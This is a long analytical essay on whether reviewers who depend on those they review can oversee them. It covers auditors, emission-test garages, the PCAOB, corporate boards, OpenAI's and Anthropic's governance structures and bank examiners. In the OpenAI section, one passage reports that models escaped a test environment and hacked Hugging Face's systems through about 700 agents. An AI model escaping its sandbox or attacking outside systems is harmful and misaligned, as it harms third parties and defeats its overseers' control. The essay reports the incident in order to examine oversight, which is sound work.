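If clients choose their reviewers, more competition among reviewers can weaken oversight. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies car emission tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. The state restricts what garages may charge, so a garage can't attract many drivers with lower prices, but it can attract them by passing cars that ought to fail.

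In records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, the researchers found that garages with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing his car. This is a correlation, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. Still, a garage's risk of losing a customer by failing his car is a much smaller version of the mechanism DeAngelo proposed for auditors.

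The garages also give reason to doubt that many independent evaluators would keep one another honest. Competition rewards whatever the customer wants, and a driver with a smoky engine wants a pass. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an industry with a few large audit firms may be more careful of its reputation, but they add that recent American history shows concentration isn't enough by itself. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of only five large firms.

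### South Korea assigns auditors to listed companies

Since 2019, South Korea has let a listed company choose its own auditor for six years in a row, after which the regulator appoints one for the next three. Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act* calls the measure a last resort. The country had already required companies to change auditors every six years, but large frauds continued, mainly in shipbuilding and construction.

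In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim find that designation is associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure is earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profits between years to make the company look steadier than it is. The result holds for other measures, though it varies with the kind of auditor. Other Korean research found more corrections by auditors and a sharp fall in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates.

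Companies dispute what these numbers mean. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports their argument that an auditor appointed by the regulator may refuse all but the most conventional accounting treatments. That would also reduce accruals without making the accounts more accurate. They are right that strictness is not accuracy, and none of the Korean studies could check the true figures as Gujarat's second set of readings did. An auditor who expects to leave after three years and fears blame from the regulator has a reason to be too cautious.

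The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to the survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Designation can't account for all of the increase, because the same law also set standard hours for audits. But one company's fee jumped from 23 million won to 422 million in one year after it signed with a designated auditor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*.

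Korea changed who picks the auditor, but the company still negotiates and pays the fee. Because it can't go elsewhere, it is in a weak position to bargain. In Gujarat, the flat fee prevented auditors from overcharging plants that couldn't switch. Some of the increase in Korean fees presumably paid for more work, since fees may have been too low before, but a company forced to accept an auditor also needs some protection from that auditor.

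The pressure on fees reversed when the first companies went back to choosing their own auditors in 2023. Herald Business reported in 2026 that large accounting firms were undercutting one another to win the biggest companies, and that the firms themselves worried about the effect on quality. This was a return of the low-balling that DeAngelo described.

In 2023 the government considered lengthening the free period to nine years or shortening the designated period to two. Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* reports that it kept the original pattern. Since then policy has moved towards more designation. Regulators' plans from early 2026 combine more designation with heavier penalties, according to Forvis Mazars' *Korean insights & regulatory updates*.

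In July 2026 the Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, proposed letting mid-sized firms with top marks for audit quality take on designated audits of large listed companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission*, major accounting firms would also have to set up committees to supervise audit quality, with an outside chair and a majority of outside members. Any such bodies had previously consisted only of insiders.

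Under the proposal, Korea would make designation a reward, deliberately using audit firms' desire for reappointment to motivate them. A firm that wants more of these audits would have to impress the regulator, and pleasing the client would not help it get them. This works only as long as the regulator can tell good audits from bad ones and has no reason of its own to prefer audits that raise no problems.

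### Rotation and bans on other services

Most countries still let clients choose their auditors and have tried to make auditors less dependent on them in other ways. Besides limiting consulting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor of an American public company. It also made the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change the whole audit firm, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't require it.

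The European Union went further with Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since 2016. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change their audit firm after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four years. A member state can extend the limit to twenty years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to twenty-four if it appoints two firms jointly. The regulation also bans audit firms from providing a long list of other services to their audit clients, and caps the fees for those it allows at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

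Partner rotation addresses a problem like David Duncan's, whose career at Andersen depended on Enron. But the new partner works for the same firm, which would lose the same quasi-rents if the client left. Firm rotation does reduce the quasi-rents at stake, though only as the limit approaches. The auditor in the earlier worked example, who did better by keeping quiet, had ten years of surplus ahead of her. The numbers change as those years run down:

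| Years of surplus still ahead | Value today | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.46m | $1.72m | $0.90m |
| 5 | $1.52m | $1.06m | $0.90m |
| 4 | $1.27m | $0.89m | $0.90m |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0.90m |

With these invented figures, reporting becomes the auditor's better choice when she has four years left. That happens in her sixth year under a ten-year limit, and in her second under Korea's system, which lets companies choose their auditor for six years. A twenty-year limit would give a dishonest client about sixteen years with an auditor who has more to lose by reporting than by staying silent.

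Gujarat's auditors concealed about two-thirds of the breaches, although by this arithmetic the three-year limit should have made them honest from the beginning. The table leaves out the other plants that might hire an auditor next. Even if she must leave one client soon, she still wants those plants to see her as lenient. Korea's experience with its earlier six-year rule suggests the same.

The research on partner rotation is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. Perhaps the departing partner expected a colleague to go through the files, and the new partner looked at them afresh. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation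 and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) uses American data covering many more companies. It finds no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign of a benefit when a new partner took over.

Changing the whole firm costs more because the new auditors don't know the company. Italy has required it since 1975, long before the European rule. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal but charged about 16% less, so low-balling continued despite rotation. Companies' reported earnings were also of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years.

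A new auditor may therefore be more willing to report a problem but less able to find it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial auditing should last longer than a year, because learning a large company's books takes a long time, while measuring a chimney's emissions takes little knowledge of the plant's history. Rotation and random assignment both have greater disadvantages when the thing under review is more complicated.

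### Who checks the auditors?

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. It sets the standards for audits of American public companies, inspects the firms that perform them and can punish those firms. Its inspections serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat, but the client still chooses the auditor.

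The PCAOB gets its money mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Auditors therefore can't threaten its income. But the SEC appoints and can remove the PCAOB's board members and must approve its budget, so whoever controls the SEC has strong influence over the inspectors.

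The SEC has recently used all three powers. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign in July 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. By early 2026 the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY, as the board's chair. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts milder inspection results and fewer punishments.

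The SEC approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1m, 9.4% less than the previous year's. The budget cut 47 staff positions and reduced pay by 52% for the chair and 42% for other board members, whose salaries critics had long said were far above those of other federal officials. In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350m, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

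The PCAOB has also begun to change how it supervises audit firms. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. The following month, Korea's regulator proposed new outside supervision of that country's large firms. In August the PCAOB announced that it would close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate less on individual audits and more on the systems behind them. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes his reason: "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements". He has a point, but results for individual audits are the easiest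 for outsiders to compare from year to year.

Those results improved sharply in the latest reports. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms together, that share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's share fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the last three years. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for twelve years, estimates the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000 (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the figure would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued.

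Kramer suspects that the board, or the SEC above it, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Audit firms see a draft of each report and can contest it before the board and then the SEC. In July 2026, one law firm told them that there had never been a better time to try. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, while a year earlier all four had the same date, which could mean that some firms contested their drafts. Kramer also notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, the firm whose results improved most, and that neither agency has said whether they recused themselves from its report.

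Kramer admits that he is piling one speculation on another. The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have chosen easier audits or applied the standards differently. The PCAOB published an analysis of the previous year's improvement but not of this one, and the law keeps its dealings with the firms confidential, so the public can't tell whether audits got better or inspections got more lenient. But firms are allowed to discuss their inspection findings with the audit committees of the companies they audit. Kramer urges the directors on those committees to ask what changed between the draft and the final report.

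## Can directors check the people who put them on the board?

Kramer wants directors to question audit firms, but directors are reviewers themselves. Shareholders own a company but can't supervise its managers from day to day, so they elect a board to do it. The board hires the chief executive, sets his pay, approves his biggest decisions and can dismiss him. It also advises him, which can conflict with supervising him.

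At a company with many small shareholders, the board usually proposes one candidate for each seat, and few candidates lose. Whoever draws up the list therefore effectively chooses the directors, and chief executives have traditionally had a large say in it. So a director who wants another term may need the goodwill of the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to be able to fire.

### What makes a director independent

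Since the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required most listed companies to give a majority of board seats to independent directors. Under both exchanges' rules, a director is not independent if, within the past three years, the company employed her, employed a close relative as an executive, or paid her more than $120,000 in a year for anything except board service. Business ties can disqualify her too. On the New York exchange, she is not independent if she works for a firm that trades with the company and the payments in a year exceed $1m or 2% of her firm's revenue, whichever is larger.

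That limit is generous. The head of a bank with revenue of $10bn could count as independent on a software company's board even if the bank paid the company $199m a year.

Neither list covers who proposed the director, so an old friend of the chief executive can pass. One practical reason is that payments and family relationships leave records an exchange can check, while friendship mostly doesn't. Another is that a rule against directors recommended by an interested person would exclude a great many of them. The exchanges instead try to deal with selection by requiring independent directors to handle nominations, but those directors may owe their own seats to the chief executive.

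The New York exchange also says its concern is independence from management, so owning even a large block of shares doesn't by itself disqualify a director. That approach makes more sense when the danger is an unsupervised chief executive than when it is a dominant owner.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, which the exchanges leave out. They called these directors co-opted. If six of ten directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 0.6.

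They also used a version that weights directors by years of service, because newcomers may have less influence. Suppose the six co-opted directors have served three years each and the other four have served eight. The co-opted directors account for 18 of the board's 50 years of service, so weighted co-option is only 0.36.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened as the share of co-opted directors rose. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more. Higher investment can be good for a company, but it may also reflect weak oversight, since managers often like running bigger companies and a strict board would be expected to restrain that.

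The share of directors who were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive arrived explained more than the conventional count of independent directors did. The two measures can differ widely. If eight of ten directors meet the exchange's independence test but six of those eight joined after the chief executive, only two count under the stricter measure.

These results are correlations, and some could arise without weak oversight. A good chief executive keeps the job longer, so more directors join during his time, and a board that has watched him succeed for years may be right to forgive a bad year. Coles and colleagues controlled for the chief executive's tenure, which answers part of this objection, but tenure doesn't fully measure how good a manager is.

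The date a director joined is also only a rough guide to who picked her. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) looked at selection more directly, comparing companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or where there was no such committee, with companies whose committee excluded him. The first group appointed fewer independent outsiders and more directors with conflicts of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably to the news. Investors seem to have thought that an independent director mattered less if the chief executive had helped to pick her.

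Neither study can distinguish between the possible reasons for a director's loyalty. She may feel grateful, she may want renomination, or the chief executive may have picked her because she already agreed with him. Caleb Strong thought in 1787 that gratitude was harmless, but the research on boards can't show whether he was right.

### What a friendly board gets to hear

Directors usually learn about the company from the chief executive they supervise. Adams and Ferreira (2007) model this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A chief executive who tells his board more gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The stricter he expects the board to be, the less he wants to tell it.

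Suppose, with invented figures, that good advice on a project is worth $1m to the chief executive and getting his own way is worth $3m. He will share what he knows if:

value of advice > chance that an informed board blocks him × value of getting his way

A friendly board that would block him 20% of the time costs him an expected $0.6m, so he tells it everything. A stricter board that would block him half the time costs him an expected $1.5m, so he keeps bad news to himself and the board has little to act on. The strictest board he would still confide in blocks him just under a third of the time. A board that never blocks him also hears everything, but it does not check him.

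So the model supports making a board friendly only up to a point. It also depends on the chief executive controlling what the board learns. If staff can go directly to directors, or if outside evaluators report to them, he gains less by keeping quiet, and a strict board becomes more attractive. Adams and Ferreira also consider two-board systems, in which a chief executive can take advice from one board while the other supervises him.

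Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, tested whether outside directors are more effective at companies that are easier to understand. They studied the effect of rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors, because those companies hadn't simply chosen the boards that suited them. They judged how hard each company was to understand by how many financial analysts followed it and how much those analysts disagreed or erred in their forecasts. Performance improved after outside directors joined companies that were easy to understand, and worsened after they joined companies that were hard to understand.

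An AI developer is presumably in the second group, since much of what matters about an unreleased model is known only to its staff. But Duchin and colleagues measured company performance, and a company can perform well while imposing risks on other people. An outsider who makes an AI developer slower and less profitable could still be a good check on safety. The study gives more reason to worry about directors' ignorance than about their independence, because directors who can't find out what is happening won't do much good, whoever appointed them.

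### When one owner chooses the whole board

A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the board, often because he holds special shares with extra votes. He can vote a director out, while a chief executive has to rely on influencing nominations. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that the usual independence rules do little at such companies, because directors depend on the controller to stay on the board and have no comparable reason to please the other investors.

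Bebchuk and Hamdani would let the controller choose most of the board and run the business, but would give public investors a say over the election or removal of some directors. Those directors would vet decisions where the controller's interests conflict with everyone else's, such as whether the company should buy another business he owns. Madison similarly said the executive's appointment must come from a different source or carry a different tenure.

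Some countries give minority shareholders a say in choosing directors. Italian law reserves board seats for candidates they nominate. Since 2014, Britain has required independent directors of companies with a controlling shareholder to also win a vote of the other shareholders. But if a candidate loses that vote, the company can hold a second vote about three months later that includes the controller. The other shareholders can therefore embarrass the controller and delay an appointment, but they can't block it.

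The main objection is that giving seats to a rival group could divide the board and weaken a founder whose long-term view has benefited everyone. Bebchuk and Hamdani respond by limiting those directors' special role to conflicts of interest. A harder question is whether public investors would use the power well, since many own small stakes in hundreds of companies.

By contrast, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, relaxed its rules in March 2025. When a controlling shareholder makes a deal with the company, other shareholders can sue, and a judge may examine whether the deal was fair. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court had confirmed, in a case about the dating company Match Group, that a controller could avoid this examination only if both a committee of independent directors and the other shareholders approved the deal. Under the new law, either approval is enough,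 unless the controller is buying out all the other shareholders.

The law also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. If a listed company's board has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, including independence from the controller, judges must presume that she is disinterested unless a plaintiff produces substantial and specific facts to the contrary. The fact that someone with a stake in the deal nominated or elected her does not, by itself, count as evidence against that presumption.

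Supporters of the law wanted to give companies more certainty after several, including Tesla, moved their incorporation to other states. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, decided in early 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law against claims that it took away powers the state constitution gives to Delaware's business court. The ruling concerned the legislature's power, so it isn't evidence that a committee picked by the controller will refuse him a deal he wants. Research on co-option gives some reason to doubt that it will.

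### OpenAI before and after November 2023

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a controlling shareholder's power to choose directors to a body that is supposed to put the public ahead of profit. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, which under Delaware law must weigh a stated public purpose against their shareholders' financial interests.

| Body | Who picks its members | How long they serve | Who can change the rules | Use of its powers |
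|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, until November 2023 | Its own directors | Until a majority removes them | Its own directors | Dismissed the chief executive, who returned five days later |
| OpenAI's foundation, since October 2025 | Its own directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board | No fixed term in the restructuring agreements | The foundation, with notice to two state attorneys general for some changes | Its safety committee formally delayed models twice |
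| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | One year, renewable | The trustees, and possibly the founders and employees acting together | Appointed several directors |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until 2025 the nonprofit's board controlled the business that built and sold its models. Investors had no vote on the board's members. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, a design that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped create. Few companies have had directors who were freer, on paper, to dismiss their chief executive.

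OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors and staff, many of whom held valuable shares, campaigned to bring him back. Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, resigned.

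None of the seven channels of dependence explains this well. Altman could not refuse to reappoint the directors or cut their pay. But the directors needed staff who were willing to keep working at OpenAI, which they didn't control, and dismissing a chief executive achieves little if the staff leave with him.

The directors may also be partly to blame. They explained very little in public, and an employee with a large stake in the company had no reason to accept a heavy loss over a complaint nobody had described. With better evidence and preparation, they might have made the dismissal last, so their one failure doesn't prove that it was impossible.

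Their complaint about candour fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive tells less to a board that might stop him. Toner later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and concluded that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new directors who oversaw that review had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back, which makes the conclusion less reassuring, though not necessarily wrong.

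The episode also shows a weakness in measuring co-option by whether a director joined the board after the chief executive took office. Toner would count as co-opted because she joined in 2021 and Altman became chief executive in 2019, but she voted to fire him.

### A foundation that shares its board

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that criticised the change, examines each condition. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

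That check is strong on paper, but the foundation's directors were almost the same people as the company's. As of September 2026, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. The others would be reviewing decisions they had helped to make, which accountants list among the threats to a reviewer's judgement. The agreements required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026. In September OpenAI had yet to name one, and the two directors it had added in July had joined both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, those two directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, so the generous limits on business ties matter here too, even before OpenAI lists its shares.

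The safety committee has improved since OpenAI created it in 2024. Altman was a member at first but left later that year. The committee can now require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

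This is better evidence than most boards can offer, because the committee used its power in a way that hurt the company somewhat. How much is unclear, since OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. If a company complies without complaint, it may respect its reviewer, or the reviewer may have asked for very little.

Events that summer raised a more basic doubt about whether the committee would hear of a problem in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

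OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee its investigation. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation makes grants. By Taylor's description, the foundation's oversight consists of a few busy people who rely on the company to report its own problems.

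The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the foundation with staff and resources free of charge. That helps, but it also means that the foundation relies on staff supplied by the company it reviews. The foundation could hire its own, since its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200bn and it has announced plans to spend at least $1bn in a year on its charitable work. That stake also gives the foundation a financial interest in the company's success, so its directors may sincerely believe that a more valuable OpenAI will do more good.

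The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, create new shares that can vote for directors, or weaken the foundation's special shares. For the most important changes, the foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. Notice did not keep the American inspectors general in office, but they could sue only after being fired, while an attorney general can go to court before the change happens. The consent requirement is a weaker protection because the same people would be both requesting and granting consent. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the foundation's rights would need to survive that sale. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its power of approval.

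### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, designed a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. The founders therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it special Class T shares with the right to elect some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says the number of directors the trust elects would grow over time.

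The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This makes them less dependent on the company than a director whom a chief executive nominates, although Anthropic has said that trustees choose new members in consultation with it. The membership has changed a good deal since the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By mid-2026, according to Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, the three trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who don't know the field can still pick directors who do, but they will depend more on Anthropic to tell them what the risks are.

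The trust can't fire the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in December 2023, when investors were nervous, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus doesn't give the trust that power either. The trust would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. This extra step might make a sudden dismissal like OpenAI's less likely, but it also means that the trust's influence depends on its majority on the board.

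That majority was short-lived. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust now outnumbered the others, but one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. So for over four months the trust had the right to a majority but lacked one, and only the trustees could fix that.

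In October 2026 Anthropic published the plan for its first public sale of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a board on which the trust's directors would again form a majority. It also creates a single share for the seven founders, carrying 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. On those matters, the other shareholders could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run.

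That objection may suggest the wrong remedy for safety. Bebchuk and Hamdani want to protect public investors from a controller who might take their money. Those investors would gain from a profitable model along with the founders, so giving them board seats would not obviously help people whom the model might harm. A trust without a financial stake would protect those people better, provided that it chooses most of the directors in practice.

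Whether the trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors depends on one of the board's seven seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports that the trust directly elects three directors and other shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but that person can't join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

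If the trust and the founders disagree about the seventh director, the seat may stay empty, leaving the board split three to three. If the old rule on ties carried over, the chief executive would then have the deciding vote, and his allies could gain from rejecting every candidate. Even without that rule, an evenly split board can't dismiss him. So although each side can block the other from filling the seat, a deadlock favors the chief executive.

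Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. She is the company's president and the chief executive's sister, so she would fail the independence test both as an employee and as a relative. The trust's control of the board therefore allows an executive to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director. Shivdasani and Yermack's results suggest this matters, since companies whose chief executives took part in nominations ended up with weaker directors.

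The directors the trust has chosen so far also seem fairly independent of Anthropic. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Neither needs the board seat for his living or reputation, so they are harder to intimidate than an auditor with one big client. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, form the board's new safety and risk committee. Both start with little to lose by objecting, though they have other work and might come to see things the company's way.

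The rules for abolishing the trust are harder to establish. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of the company's charter, quotes Anthropic's early description of "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. thezvi reads the share-sale plan as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees will get a special class of shares for such votes, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

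On that reading, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. This has some merit, because engineers know more about the models than any trustee, and those who have pledged much of their wealth to charity have less to gain personally from a rushed release. Somebody also ought to be able to correct a trust that badly misjudges the risks. But a safety dispute serious enough for the trust to use its power would probably also threaten the company's value, and many of the employees voting would still own shares. The founders would be asking them to choose between their company's leaders and a few outsiders, as OpenAI's staff had to in 2023.

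The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left. After that, The Standard reports, the board will be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for any new owner to replace the directors. Longer terms would also give directors more time between elections to act against the wishes of whoever chose them. So far, the trust has appointed directors but has not publicly removed one, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if it tried.

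## Does working inside an organisation inform a reviewer or make it deferential?

Trustees and part-time directors get most of their information about a company from its staff. One remedy is to let a reviewer work inside the company. Suppose the chemical company's inspector had a desk at the plant. She would hear the night shift complain about a valve and notice which repairs kept being postponed. But she would also eat lunch with the people she reports on and need their help every day, and she might come to share their view that a little corrosion is normal.

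AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators this kind of access, citing banking as the model. Anthropic compared the six METR staff it admitted in October 2026 to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in comments published by Global Security Mag, that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get teams of rotating examiners and a process established over decades. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power as another precedent. American aviation goes further than either, because the law lets a manufacturer's own employees act for the regulator.

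### What examiners learn inside a bank

Government agencies employ American bank examiners, so banks cannot hire or dismiss them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. State banking departments supervise the rest together with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners visit most banks every twelve or eighteen months, but the largest banks have examiners on site all year.

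Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, distinguish two kinds of information an agency might want. "Hard" information, such as whether a bank holds enough capital, is easy to verify from a distance. "Soft" information, such as whether the bank's managers understand its risks, takes effort to obtain and judgement to assess. To get soft information, examiners read internal reports, question managers and auditors, and check individual transactions. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 and can order it to fix the problems they found.

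Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) estimated how much private information bank examiners gain by being on site. They compared examiners' ratings with predicted ratings and treated the difference as a sign of private information. The difference was 0.027 of a grade larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones, which is tiny on a five-grade scale but 12% of the average difference. Almost all of this effect came from privately held banks. Being on site made little difference at banks with publicly traded shares, where market prices already reveal a good deal. An unreleased AI model is presumably more like a privately held bank.

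The private information also affected banks' size. A rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9%, and the effect persisted after the researchers allowed for how strict the examiner usually was.

A region that loses its examiners can take years to recover. In the 1980s the office that supervised savings banks around Dallas lost much of its senior staff. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* describes how the national board sent 250 people from across the country in 1986. In six weeks they carried out more than three times as many examinations as the region had received in all of 1985. Many institutions had not had a full examination for two or three years.

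### Deference at the New York Fed

Regular examinations do not guarantee that supervisors act in time. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and a congressional investigation attributed it largely to its supervisors' delay in making the bank correct its problems.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know why its supervisors had failed. In the late spring of 2009 he called David Beim, who taught finance at Columbia University, as Beim recalled in testimony to the Senate (Beim, 2014). The New York Fed gave Beim unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation.

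Beim interviewed dozens of employees for his report. Several told him that supervisors paid "excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships to do their jobs. They often believed that "a non-confrontational style" would help, according to the report as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. They could legally demand information but preferred to be people whom bankers wanted to talk to.

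But the report blamed the New York Fed's own managers at least as much. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint, describes layers of approval that weakened findings, and examiners who were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. An examiner who was willing to challenge a bank could therefore still be overruled by her own managers.

Beim himself was chosen by the body he reviewed and given access on its terms, but he still wrote a harsh report. The secrecy condition weakened the last of the three steps in effective oversight, because nobody outside could press for changes until the report became public.

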